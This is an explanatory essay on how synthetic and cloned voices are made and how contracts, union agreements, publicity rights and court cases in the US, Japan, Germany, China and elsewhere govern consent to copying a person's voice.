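# Consent and licensing rules for synthetic voices as a model for governing AI copies of people

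## How a synthetic voice is made and who has a stake in it

A synthetic voice is computer-generated speech or singing, usually made from recordings of a real person. Companies have sold such voices to musicians for more than twenty years. Yamaha, the Japanese instrument maker, introduced its singing software Vocaloid in 2003, and the first two voices for it, Leon and Lola, went on sale in January 2004, according to *Hatsune Miku and the Double Nature of Voice Library Software* (Hernández Hernández, 2020). Since then, contracts, statutes and court rulings have set rules about what the person in the recordings agreed to, what she earns and what a buyer may do with her voice. AI systems now also imitate faces, writing and mannerisms, often those of people who never signed an agreement. How far the rules for voices could govern these copies depends partly on how the copying works and what it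 copies.

### Three ways to make a voice

Vocaloid originally produced singing by joining recorded fragments of a voice. A singer works through a recording list in a studio, and the company cuts the session into very short pieces and stores them in a database. The user types lyrics and places notes on a grid, and the software picks the pieces it needs, converts them to fit the notes and connects them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Music Generation* (2020) credits this process for several successful singing synthesizers. *Deep Learning for Singing Processing* (2018) points out that quality suffers unless neighbouring pieces match closely, so the singer presumably has to keep a very even voice throughout the list. Kenmochi Hideki, who developed the software at Yamaha, told Hernández Hernández that he designed it for demo songs, which are made before a producer calls in a real singer.

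The singer or actor whose recordings go into a synthetic voice is its voice provider. A voicebank is the database or model that a company sells or shares so that other people can make it sing or speak. In practice, building a voice by joining recorded fragments requires the voice provider's cooperation, because hardly anyone's published songs contain all the sounds of a language, sung cleanly and without accompaniment.

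A model trained on one person's recordings doesn't need stored fragments. The company collects recordings, typically hours of them, and software learns from them how to turn a written score into that person's sound. In the design that *Synthetic Singers* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls "cascaded", an acoustic model predicts the pattern of frequencies for each moment, and a second program, the vocoder, converts the pattern into sound. Early statistical versions sounded static and buzzy on long notes. By 2018 neural networks had matched or beaten joined fragments in listening tests. They could also learn pitch and timbre (the tone colour that distinguishes two people singing the same note) together from ordinary songs.

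Training a synthetic voice therefore requires recordings of a person but not their participation. Hiring someone for a studio session is the easiest way to get hours of clean audio, but an audiobook narrator has already recorded that much, and Pan and colleagues mention that the developers of one system, DeepSinger, used a large amount of singing from the internet.

Zero-shot cloning copies a voice from a short sample. A developer first trains one large model on many people's voices, so that it learns how voices differ in general. A user then supplies a clip of someone who was not in the training data, and the model produces new audio in that person's voice with no further training. Seconds of speech are enough, according to *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026), a study of speech recognition for people with a speech impairment. When that work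 began, it was an open question whether such clones reliably keep the peculiarities of an impaired voice.

Singing took longer to clone. Qian, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoulX-Singer* that early systems could reproduce only the singers in their training data. They trained their model on more than 42,000 hours of vocals, extracted from finished songs with software that removes the accompaniment and echo, and tested it on 50 singers absent from that data. They measured likeness with a speaker-verification program, which turns each clip into a list of numbers and compares the lists, with 1 as a perfect match. The clones scored about 0.92 in Mandarin and 0.91 in English, while an earlier system, TCSinger, scored 0.82 and 0.73. When the model used a Mandarin sample to produce English singing, the score was 0.90. These scores are a program's estimates, and the team did not report asking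 listeners whether they recognised the singers.

None of this needs the singer's cooperation, because public tools can extract the vocal from an album track for use as the sample. Qian and colleagues leave consent to users and encourage them to respect it. They report that the Mandarin singers in their test set agreed to the use of their voices, but they describe no such agreement from the singers in the 42,000 hours. Those singers also have some stake in the model, although nobody will recognize them in its output.

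A clone's delivery can also differ from that of its sample. Pan and colleagues treat "who sings" and "how to sing" as separate things for a system to represent. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) makes the same distinction for speech: the sample shows who is speaking, and the text determines the delivery. In listening tests, its clones depended less on how expressive the sample was, so a clone made from a flat reading won't necessarily sound flat.

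### The voice, the recording, the model, the output and the character

People say "her voice" for at least five different things, and different parties usually control them.

| | What it is | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | The sound by which listeners know a particular person | That person, as far as local law gives her a right |
| Recording | A captured performance, such as a song, a studio session or a line of dialogue | The copyright owner, often a label or producer |
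| Voice model | The database or trained software that produces new audio in the voice | The company that built it, within its contract with the voice provider |
| Output | The audio a user makes with the model | The user, within the contract she accepted to use it |
| Character | The name, drawing and story that go with the model | The company or artist who owns the copyright in it |

The table assumes that whoever built the voice had permission. The third row changes considerably for a voice cloned from a short sample, because the developer of the cloning model may never have heard of the speaker and the user who supplies the clip may have no contract with her.

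People most often confuse the recording with the voice. In the United States, copyright lets the owner of a sound recording stop others from duplicating or rearranging the actual sounds in it, but not from making a new recording that imitates those sounds, however closely. Copyright does not cover the voice itself. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) describes a voice as the product of biology and environment and, for performers, of training and talent. That does not make it a work that somebody authored and fixed in a medium. The legal scholar Rothman (2024) writes in *Copyright Office Calls for Congressional Action on Digital Replicas* that copyrightable works can capture a voice that is not itself copyrightable.

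An actor or singer who signs a standard contract typically assigns the copyright in the work to the producer. A label can therefore own every recording a singer ever made, but neither the label nor the singer holds a copyright in how she sounds.

In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, the New York federal judge Oetken (2025) had to consider these things separately. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, said that the text-to-speech company Lovo had hired them through a freelance website for what it described as internal research and test scripts, then sold clones of their voices to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". Lovo asked the court to dismiss the case, and at that stage the judge assumes that the actors' account is true.

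On the same facts, the judge ruled differently on the recording, the training, the clones' output and the voice itself. Sage's claim over her recording survived because Lovo had apparently played part of it in a pitch to investors. The copyright claim over training failed because the actors hadn't explained in their complaint what training is, but the judge let them try again. Their copyright claim over the output failed because the clones spoke new words, and imitating a voice doesn't copy a recording. The claim over the voice went ahead under New York's civil rights law, which forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent.

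Lovo called Snow and Coleman "fictitious characters". By the actors' account, each was a direct copy of one person's voice, with no other voices blended in, and little besides the names was fictitious. Giving a voice a character, even one with its own face, costume and following, does not settle whose voice it is.

Rights in the output can depend on the voice provider as well as the company. Crypton Future Media, a Japanese voicebank company, says that it holds no rights in the songs people make with its products, just as an instrument maker would hold none. Lovo told paying subscribers that they had full commercial rights in whatever they generated. Both statements describe the company's own position, but a company cannot sign away a claim that belongs to the voice provider unless she gave it the power to do so.

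### Four sets of rules

Voicebank licences are private contracts. The company has one with the voice provider and another, the end-user licence, with each buyer. These contracts generally bind only those who accepted them.

Character terms are published rules on what the public may do with a character's name and image. Crypton's 2009 licence, which covers Hatsune Miku and the company's other characters, permits non-commercial use that respects public morality and other people's rights. Copyright in the character backs these terms, so they matter to anyone who draws or reproduces it, including people who never bought the software.

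Union agreements set minimum terms for consent and pay when an employer makes a digital replica of a performer. A digital replica is a realistic computer-made voice or likeness, identifiable as a particular performer, in something that performer did not perform. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and other performers, ratified an agreement of this kind with film and television producers in December 2023, and by mid-2024 it had others with a voice-AI company and several record labels. Each agreement binds the employers that sign it, for the work it covers.

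The right of publicity is a person's legal right to control commercial use of their identity, including, in many places, their voice. It binds everyone subject to the law that grants it, whether or not they signed an agreement, but it varies widely between American states, and many limit it to commercial uses. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that has not yet become law, would create a federal right over digital replicas.

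If a stranger copies a voice provider's voice but not the character she voices, only the right of publicity offers her much protection. Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* that on 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court became the first Japanese court to recognise a right in a person's voice. The anime actor Kenjiro Tsuda had sued over a TikTok account whose anonymous operator used an AI clone of his voice to narrate more than 180 videos. Tsuda had no licence or union agreement to enforce against the operator. The court held that exploiting the commercial appeal of his voice infringed his publicity rights, but it refused to order the videos' deletion because the account had already closed.

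### An invented singer

Suppose a singer called Ruta spends a week recording a voicebank for a small software company. The company sells it together with Pim, a cartoon lighthouse keeper, and thousands of buyers write songs for Pim to sing. The next year Ruta plays a smuggler in a video game for a studio that has signed a union agreement. She uses a rasp quite unlike the voice she gave Pim. She has also made two albums of her own for a record label. Then a stranger takes a chorus from one of the albums, removes the instruments, feeds the vocal to a cloning model and posts new songs in Ruta's voice.

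The company needs Ruta's agreement to record her and to build and sell the voicebank, and each buyer needs the company's agreement to use it. Whether Ruta can object to a particular song, such as an advertisement for a party she detests, depends on her contract with the company and the company's contract with the buyer. Someone who only wants to draw Pim needs the company's permission, which its character terms may already give everyone, but does not obviously need Ruta's. It is less clear whose agreement the company needs to put Pim on a stage, speaking live to an audience in Ruta's voice.

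The game studio has Ruta's recorded lines and probably owns the smuggler character. If it wants a model that can deliver new lines in the smuggler's rasp, the union agreement will address consent and pay. But the software company already sells a voicebank of Ruta's voice, and a patient buyer might use it to produce something close to the rasp. Would that buyer then owe anything to Ruta, to the studio, or to neither?

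The stranger has not agreed to anything. The label may have a complaint about the copy of the chorus that went into the software, but the new songs contain none of the sounds in its recordings, so copyright in those recordings does not obviously cover them. Ruta may have a right of publicity if the applicable law protects voices and the stranger's use counts as commercial. If he gives the songs away, many American states' laws may not help her.

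If the stranger instead takes his sample from a Pim song that a buyer made and posted online, rather than from the albums, the sample is output, and the buyer may be happy to let him have it. The clone still sounds like Ruta, who sang none of the notes he used.

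## When a synthetic voice counts as a particular person's voice

A voicebank contract names the singer, so the parties know whose voice the software produces. Without a contract, somebody has to decide whether the voice in a recording is Ruta's or only resembles hers. The test is identifiability, which means that listeners can tell which real person the synthetic voice sounds like. Courts and lawmakers disagree about which listeners count, whether those listeners may consider the title and pictures that accompany the recording, and whether they must believe the person really spoke or only be reminded of her. As a result, the same clone can pass one version of the test and fail another.

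### Human sound-alikes in American law

The American rule comes from lawsuits over car and snack commercials. In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a television commercial. Her manager refused, so the agency hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. Friends of Hedwig thought they were hearing Midler. The agency had permission to use the song and did not use Midler's name or picture.

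In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that the singer Bette Midler could sue over an advertisement that imitated her voice. California's statute on the commercial use of a person's voice did not help her, because it covered only a person's actual voice and the one in the advertisement belonged to another singer, Ula Hedwig. The judges relied instead on common law, the rules that courts develop themselves. They held that a company commits a wrong if it imitates a professional singer's voice to sell a product, provided that the voice is distinctive and widely known and the imitation is deliberate.

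Four years later, in *Waits v. Frito-Lay*, the same court upheld most of an award of about $2.5 million to the singer Tom Waits, who refused on principle to make commercials. Frito-Lay had advertised its corn chips with a singer who imitated Waits's gravelly voice. The trial judge had told the jury that people familiar with Waits's voice had to believe he was the one singing, and that merely being reminded of him was not enough.

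That demanding standard suits a case in which the advertiser hoped to fool people, but it suits AI covers less well. If a stranger posts a song titled "AI Ruta", Ruta's fans will recognise her voice but know that she did not sing it.

The NO FAKES Act, a pending federal bill, would apply to a replica that is "readily identifiable" as a particular individual's voice or likeness. A listener can identify a singer's voice without believing that she performed, so on its face this wording would reach an honestly labelled cover. The individual would not need to be famous. California's legislators had already used the phrase for photographs, where a person is readily identifiable if someone looking with the naked eye can reasonably determine that she is the person pictured. The equivalent test for sound would presumably be whether an ordinary listener could identify the voice without laboratory equipment.

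Not every jurisdiction requires the speaker to be famous. The voice claim in *Lehrman v. Lovo* went ahead under New York's statute, although neither actor was a celebrity whose voice the general public would know.

### The Japanese Justice Ministry's test

Japan has no statute that directly protects a person's voice. Judges developed its right of publicity case by case, and by the summer of 2026 none had applied it to a voice. In April the Justice Ministry convened a panel of eight scholars and practising lawyers, chaired by Tamura Yoshiyuki of the University of Tokyo, to work out how existing law applies to AI copies of faces and voices. The panel met five times in about three months. The ministry released the panel's report on 7 August and wants lawyers, rights holders and businesses to use it as guidelines, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel OKs Protection of Right of Voice*. The report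 is not a law or ordinance, as the law-firm handout *AIは、誰の顔と声を借りてよいのか* (miyake.gr.jp, 2026) stresses, so judges are free to disagree with it.

The panel built on a 2012 Supreme Court judgment about Pink Lady, a singing duo. The two women had sued after a magazine printed small black-and-white photographs of them in a three-page article about dieting with their dance routines. They lost, but the court recognised that a name or likeness can have the power to attract customers and that the person it belongs to may control that power. Using a name or likeness without permission is unlawful if the sole aim is to exploit that power. The court gave three examples: selling the likeness as something to enjoy for its own sake, putting it on goods to make them stand out, and advertising with it.

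The Pink Lady judges wrote of "names, likenesses, etc." and did not mention voices. No member of the 2026 panel objected to reading "etc." as including voices, because a voice distinguishes one person from another and symbolises her personality. The official summary of the report by Japan's Justice Ministry (2026), *肖像、声等の無断利用による民事責任の在り方に関する検討会 取りまとめ報告書*, sets out the resulting test. AI output is rarely identical to the person's real voice, so a court asks whether customers can identify a merely similar voice as hers. It weighs how similar the voice is together with everything else that points to her.

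The voice itself includes its timbre and the person's way of singing. The context may include the title, the video's description and the setting in which the video appeared. The panel needed the context because it accepted that a voice alone identifies a person less reliably than a name or a face.

A footnote in the ministry's last draft, *取りまとめ報告書（案）* (2026), treats voiceprint analysis as a possible but not decisive factor in whether a synthetic voice counts as a particular person's. The legal question is whether somebody is exploiting the voice's appeal to customers. The similarity scores that engineers use to test singing clones would have the same limited value. Two clips can score as a close match even if listeners don't associate them with anyone, and listeners might still immediately recognize the person behind a poor imitation because it reproduces one famous habit.

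The draft also describes a 2005 Tokyo court decision on a weak resemblance. A pachinko machine, a Japanese gambling game, showed a cartoon figure for 0.3 seconds in clothes and a pose somewhat like those of the rock singer Yazawa Eikichi. The court saw some likeness, but not enough for people who knew Yazawa to recognise him easily, and he lost.

In one of the panel's invented cases, a user makes an AI clone of singer X perform somebody else's song, posts it and earns money from it. If he titles it "I had AI singer X sing A's song", the title counts against him in the panel's view because it tells listeners whose voice they are hearing, even though the word "AI" keeps them from being deceived. The wording of the summary suggests that the title counts in combination with a similar voice. If the voice sounded nothing like X, the user would still be exploiting X's name, but it is hard to see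 how he would be using X's voice.

A disclaimer can matter under a different Japanese law, the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. The Act forbids using a well-known sign of somebody's business in a way that causes confusion, and a note that X had nothing to do with the song may prevent that confusion. If the sign is famous, rather than just well known, the Act doesn't require confusion.

Even if a voice identifies a person, the right of publicity covers it only if it has the power to attract customers. The person need not be nationally famous. The draft cites a 2017 case in which the Osaka High Court found this power in the likeness of a fitness trainer known mainly to followers of one exercise programme. A few thousand devoted listeners may be enough for Ruta. Someone with no audience would have to rely on the other right the panel recognised, which protects the dignity and peace of mind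 of anyone whose voice is misused.

The panel adopted a different threshold for that right, at least in its sexual examples. If somebody generates audio of a voice actor apparently reading an obscene text, it is enough that she recognises the recording as being of her, unless other evidence shows that it could not be. Customers need not recognise her, and it makes little difference whether she is a professional. An accidental resemblance may affect whether the person who posted the audio was at fault and whether the actor has to tolerate it.

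I can see the logic of letting the purpose of each right decide whose recognition matters.

 A rule about commercial appeal has to ask what customers hear, whereas humiliation doesn't depend on an audience that knows the victim.

### Tsuda v. TikTok

The Tokyo judgment in Kenjiro Tsuda's case came less than two months after the report. Tsuda had sued the operator of TikTok in November 2025 to have the narrated videos deleted. His complaint listed at least 188 of them, posted between July 2024 and September 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Lawsuit Filed in Japan against AI-Generated Voice Use* (2026). The videos covered urban legends, the paranormal and everyday trivia. The account had more than 210,000 followers and earned roughly $3,000 a month or more, according to Amber V's *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed* (2026).

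Tsuda's lawyers argued that the uploader gave commonplace facts commercial value by having a famous voice read them. They relied on Tsuda's publicity rights and the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. TikTok replied that the narrator had a "generic male voice" and pointed to a website on which the uploader said he had trained the AI on a friend's voice.

These are two separate defences. Calling a voice generic means denying that listeners would connect it with a particular person. That was harder for TikTok to argue because, as Yamaguchi reports, viewers often remarked on the resemblance to Tsuda. The account was also called "Nanami", and one of Tsuda's best-known characters is Kento Nanami. A name like that would count as context under the ministry's test. But the viewers' comments would be weaker evidence under the instruction in *Waits*, because a viewer who writes that the narrator sounds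 just like Tsuda may well suspect that it isn't him.

The ministry asks whether customers identify the voice as Tsuda's. The story about the friend concerns where the voice came from, so it does not answer that question even if it is true. It would matter more under *Midler*, which requires the imitation to be deliberate.

The court accepted that the right of publicity covers voices, but dismissed the claim because there was nothing left to delete by the time of the judgment. According to TBS NEWS DIG's *【速報】声が「パブリシティ権」の保護対象と認める判決*, the uploader had removed the account and its videos around the end of May 2026, and TikTok's servers automatically erased the data about a month later. The presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, called the human voice "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait", which is close to the Supreme Court's language about names and likenesses.

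Accounts differ on how far the judge went. Yamaguchi quotes her as saying that it is appropriate to regard unauthorised use as an infringement when there is an obvious intention of exploiting Tsuda's commercial appeal. News On Japan's *Tokyo Court Recognizes Voice Rights in Landmark AI Ruling* reports only that the court ruled such use "can" infringe. Either way, the court did not need this point to decide the case, and a district court's view does not bind other Japanese courts. The judgment is good evidence that voices are covered, but weaker evidence of how close a resemblance has to be.

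### The German voice of Bruce Willis

On 20 August 2025, the Berlin II Regional Court awarded €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, the actor who dubs Bruce Willis into German, after a YouTuber used an AI voice resembling Lehmann's in two videos that also promoted an online shop. The amount was the court's estimate of what a licence for the two videos would have cost. The court treated the voice as part of Lehmann's general right of personality, which German courts also apply to names and pictures.

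Many Germans have known Lehmann's voice for decades and can recognize it without being able to name him. On hearing it, they would probably think first of Willis, whose own voice is quite different. A test that required listeners to name the speaker would not work for dubbing actors, whose voices are often familiar to people who have never seen their faces.

### What listeners can actually hear

In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played people pairs of clips and asked whether both came from the same speaker. When one clip was real and the other was an AI clone of that speaker, participants judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. In a separate task, they recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

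The first figure is the relevant one for identifiability, and it suggests that current clones usually resemble the speaker closely enough to be matched with her. The second concerns deception. A law that depends on what listeners believe needs both figures, because a listener might recognise the speaker and still notice that a machine is talking.

Neither task closely reproduces a court case. Participants compared two clips of people they did not know, while Tsuda's audience remembered years of his performances but had no reference clip to play alongside the video. People are probably better at recognising a voice they know, and may also be better at noticing flaws in a copy of it. Viewers also see the video's title and account name. An experiment closer to the ministry's test would play clones to an actor's own fans and vary the title.

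### People who happen to sound alike

The hardest cases involve a real person whose natural voice resembles someone else's. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT with a voice called Sky. Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*, said that it sounded "eerily similar" to her own. She had turned down a request from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to voice the system, and he posted the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration. OpenAI replied that Sky was the natural voice of another professional actress, whom it had hired before approaching Johansson, but it still withdrew the voice.

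NPR, the American public radio network, asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others were. The software sometimes ranked Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell above her, though nobody had accused OpenAI of copying Hathaway. People thought of Johansson partly because of the film and Altman's post. The Japanese panel would weigh this kind of context, which a voice comparison cannot measure.

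David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, made a similar complaint in January 2026, when he sued Google in California over the male voice in NotebookLM, a program that turns documents into podcast-style conversations. Friends and colleagues had written to him about the resemblance, and he alleged that the voice reproduced his cadence and even his filler words. A forensic firm's software gave a 53% to 60% confidence that his voice had been used to train the model. Google said it had hired and paid a professional actor.

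If Google is right, Greene's acquaintances could all have sincerely recognized his voice even though Google copied nobody. Their recognition would be evidence of resemblance, but they knew Greene well and may have been readier than most people to hear him. Most NotebookLM users had no title or picture to suggest his name, so his case is harder than Johansson's under the ministry's test. Under *Midler*, he would also need to show that the imitation was deliberate.

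The actors whose voices were used for Sky and NotebookLM also have an interest in how this is decided. If resemblance alone were enough, the more famous of two people with similar voices could prevent the other from licensing her own. Requiring deliberate imitation protects the less famous person, but a company could get around that rule by auditioning actors until one happens to sound right. Evidence beyond the voice itself, such as casting notes, earlier offers to the star and hints in the advertising, can help a court distinguish this tactic from coincidence.

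## What counts as consent to copying a voice

Even if listeners can identify a synthetic voice as Ruta's, she may have agreed to it. People in her position have often agreed to something. The two actors in *Lehrman v. Lovo* were paid to record scripts and delivered the files, and Lovo later called its use of their voices "fully permissioned". To judge a claim like that, a court has to ask which acts the actors agreed to and how they agreed.

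### Recording, training, generating and publishing

Selling a synthetic voice usually involves four acts: recording a person, training a model on the recordings, generating new audio and publishing it. The company may leave the last two to its customers. Permission for one act does not imply permission for the next. Ruta's contract with the game studio covers recording her lines and publishing them in the game, but it might not mention training. An actor who sends in an audition has agreed to even less, since she expects only that somebody will listen and decide whether to hire her.

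Researchers sometimes generate clones without publishing them. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), a study of how well software can trace a clone to a professional voice actor, cloned the voices of roughly 40 to 120 actors for each test and used the results only for internal measurements. The researchers acknowledge that the actors did not consent, and they refuse to treat a lack of objections as consent. In their defence, they say that they anonymised the data, that they offered a way to have a voice removed, and that speaker-recognition researchers routinely use collections of public recordings without asking the speakers. A clone kept in a laboratory poses much less risk to an actor than one used to sell insurance, but low risk doesn't amount to permission.

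Several American lawsuits concern the use of voices to train AI. Book narrators and others allege that Google and Meta used their voices to develop AI systems, and in August 2026 both companies were asking federal judges to dismiss the claims, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). A narrator has normally agreed to the recording and sale of an audiobook, but that does not settle whether a developer needs a further agreement before training on it.

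### The parts of a valid consent

An agreement to copy a voice can be stronger or weaker depending on five things:

- Knowledge: before she agrees, the person knows that somebody will copy her voice and what the copy is for.
- Specificity: the agreement describes the permitted uses closely enough for her to tell whether a particular use is among them.
- A separate signed document: the permission to copy has its own page and signature, apart from the contract that hires her.
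- Bargaining help: a lawyer, agent or union negotiates the terms on her behalf.
- The power to withdraw: she can end the permission later, and the company must then stop making new audio in her voice.

An agreement can have some of these without the others. Ruta may know that a company is going to clone her voice and still sign a licence for "all purposes", with almost no idea where the clone will be used. Or she may sign a contract with a very specific clause on page 30 without reading it. None of the five guarantees a fair price, though a good negotiator should help her get one.

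### What California's law and the NO FAKES Act require

California passed AB 2602 in 2024 to deal with clauses that let an employer replace a performer with a copy of her. It applies to contracts for personal or professional services and to new performances by a digital replica from 1 January 2025. Under California's *Labor Code section 927*, where the law now stands, such a clause is unenforceable if it meets all of these conditions:

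1. It allows somebody to create and use a digital replica of the person's voice or likeness in place of work she would otherwise have done in person.
2. It lacks "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses" of the replica.
3. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated her replica rights nor a union whose collective agreement addresses replicas. If she had a lawyer, the commercial terms must also appear clearly and conspicuously in a document that she signed or initialled.

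The word "all" weakens the law considerably, because a specific clause binds a performer who had no representation, and a vague clause can bind one whose lawyer negotiated it. The law firm Perkins Coie points out that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the bill's author, Ash Kalra, had suggested that a valid clause needs both specificity and representation, but the text doesn't require both. The summary in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024) describes the rule correctly: a clause fails if it is not specific and the performer has no representation.

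The second condition has an exception, in the wording reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. A clause may omit the description if the uses fit the terms of the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original recording. A studio could presumably rely on this exception to repair one of the smuggler's lines with a replica, but it would have a harder time arguing that the exception covers a new game in which the smuggler has become a priest.

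The enacted version of AB 2602 covers only the creation and use of a replica in place of the person's own work. The bill as introduced, California Legislature's *CA AB2602*, also covered clauses that allow the use of a voice to train a generative AI system. The enacted version therefore does not seem to cover a clause that lets a company train a general speech model on Ruta's recordings without ever producing an identifiable replica of Ruta's voice.

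Striking out a clause stops the company from arguing that the performer agreed to the cloning in her contract. To show that the cloning is unlawful, she still needs a law that forbids it, such as the right of publicity.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would create that underlying right and set conditions for licensing it. In the version the Senate Judiciary Committee reported in June 2026, a licence from a living adult is valid only if it is in writing, she signs it herself and it contains a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The bill as introduced would also have accepted the signature of an "authorized representative", so a manager with broad powers could have licensed a singer's voice without her seeing the document. The committee's version still lets a representative sign for a minor, but a court must approve the licence.

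The bill doesn't require a separate document or a lawyer, and it exempts licences under a collective agreement that addresses replicas. It limits how long a licence can last but gives the person no general right to end one early. People become liable for a replica when they make it available to the public without permission, and companies can also be liable for offering products designed mainly to copy specific people. Somebody who trains a model and generates Ruta's voice privately would not be liable for doing so.

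Neither California's law nor the bill defines "reasonably specific." "Narration for a series of school science videos" should be specific enough, unlike "any use in any medium." A voicebank's uses are harder to describe because it sings whatever buyers type, so the company can't list the songs in advance. It could still describe the product, the kinds of buyer and the uses it forbids, such as political advertising. A court might accept "a singing synthesizer for sale to the public" as a description of the intended use, but Ruta would learn little from it about what she will appear to sing.

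### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage could not have relied on either text, because they made their recordings in 2019 and 2020. Instead, they had a series of chat messages on Fiverr, the freelance website through which Lovo hired them.

According to the complaint, as Oetken summarises it, a user called "tomlsg" approached Sage in October 2019. The actors allege that he was Tom Lee, a co-founder of Lovo. When she asked what the recordings were for, he replied that they were test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only, and would "not require rights of any sort". She asked again whether anyone would broadcast them and got the same answer. Lovo paid her $400.

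In May 2020 another anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Lehrman for $1,200. The employee described the purpose as internal, academic research. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the scripts would not be used for anything else, and for confirmation that they would not be "repurposed and used in a different order". The employee agreed to both. The second request suggests that Lehrman was worried about his recordings being cut up and rearranged. According to the actors, neither of them knew what speech synthesis was, so they couldn't have known to ask about a machine that speaks new sentences.

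In July 2023 Lehrman and Sage listened to an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* and heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating part of it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had cooperated on the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo had used the voice, called "Kyle Snow", in advertisements and tutorials, and the actors allege that it was the software's default. They also found a clone of Sage's voice, called "Sally Coleman". After their lawyers wrote to Lovo in August 2023, the company replied that the two voices were unpopular, that sales were negligible and that it had removed them. The actors say both stayed available.

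The judge's ruling of 10 July 2025 let the contract claims proceed. Lovo had argued that the chats were too incomplete to satisfy New York's rule that certain long-lasting contracts be in writing. The judge disagreed, because the messages stated what Lovo was buying, the price and the restrictions on use. Lovo's people had used screen names, but a screen name can serve as a signature. Lovo also relied on Fiverr's terms of service, which generally give the buyer all rights in delivered work. For voice-overs, however, the terms give buyers only basic rights unless they pay extra for commercial or broadcast use, which Lovo had not done. The judge found it plausible that the chats narrowed those basic rights further.

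A consumer-protection claim also survived, along with the voice claim under New York's civil rights law and Sage's copyright claim over her recording. The judge reasoned that subscribers who used the clones without the actors' written consent could themselves be liable, so what they bought was worth less than the full commercial rights Lovo promised. *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, a law professor's commentary on the ruling, argues that subscribers should be liable only for their own advertising or trade uses. The professor also doubts that New York's statute covers selling the voice product itself, as opposed to advertising it. If that is right, Lovo needed written consent to advertise the Kyle Snow voice but perhaps not to sell it.

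The federal trademark and false-advertising claims failed because the judge held that the actors sell their voices as a service and had not shown that the voices work as brands. The copyright claim over the clones' output also failed. So did the fraud claim, because under New York law a false promise about how a buyer will use recordings is a breach of contract, and the seller generally cannot also sue for fraud over it. The judge dismissed the remaining common-law claims, mainly because the civil rights law replaces them.

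The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025 to repair their claim over training. Lovo moved to dismiss that claim a second time, according to the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. A hearing scheduled for 16 June 2026 never took place. Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which means liquidation, on 27 May, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026), and the judge paused the case the next day. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026).

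There have been no reports since then of the case resuming, so the court has not decided whether the actors' account is true or whether Lovo needed separate permission to train on their recordings. If their account is true, Lehrman and Sage had a fairly specific written agreement that did not include cloning. They consented to the recording and to limited internal use, without knowing about the training or the sale of their voices. Their questions in the chat gave them a contract claim that actors who had not asked would not have had.

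### Recordings made for another purpose

In other disputes, the company that made the recordings passed them to someone else. A Chinese voice actor surnamed Yin had recorded works for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The media company gave them to a software company and allowed it to use and modify them commercially. The software company used Yin's voice to build a text-to-speech product, which reached an app through resellers.

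In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled in Yin's favour. It held that owning the copyright in a recording does not give the owner the right to let others make an AI version of the speaker's voice. It awarded her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000, from the media company and the software company. Yin had agreed to be recorded, but the permission to train a model on her voice and generate speech from it came from the media company, which had no right to give it. She did not know about the new use, so the case did not raise the question of how specifically she had agreed to it.

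In 2018 Bev Standing, a Canadian voice actor, recorded speech for a Chinese research institute, by her account for translation. In late 2020 TikTok introduced a feature that reads users' captions aloud, and she recognised the voice as hers. Users could make it say anything, including obscenities. Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) cite her case in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* as one in which a company repurposed an actor's work without her knowledge. Standing sued in 2021, TikTok changed the voice, and they settled later that year on undisclosed terms. She may have accepted some synthetic use of her recordings, since she expected them to be useful in translation software, but she says she never agreed to have her voice published on a social network speaking words written by strangers.

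Scottish voice actor Gayanne Potter's complaint is mainly about how specific her consent was. She recorded for the text-to-speech company ReadSpeaker in 2021 and says she understood the work to be for accessibility and online learning. In 2025 she discovered that "Iona", the automated announcer on ScotRail's trains, was based on her voice. ReadSpeaker said it had already addressed her concerns with her lawyer, and ScotRail later turned to a voice based on one of its own employees. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) add in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* that passengers had no way of knowing that the announcements were synthetic or based on Potter's work.

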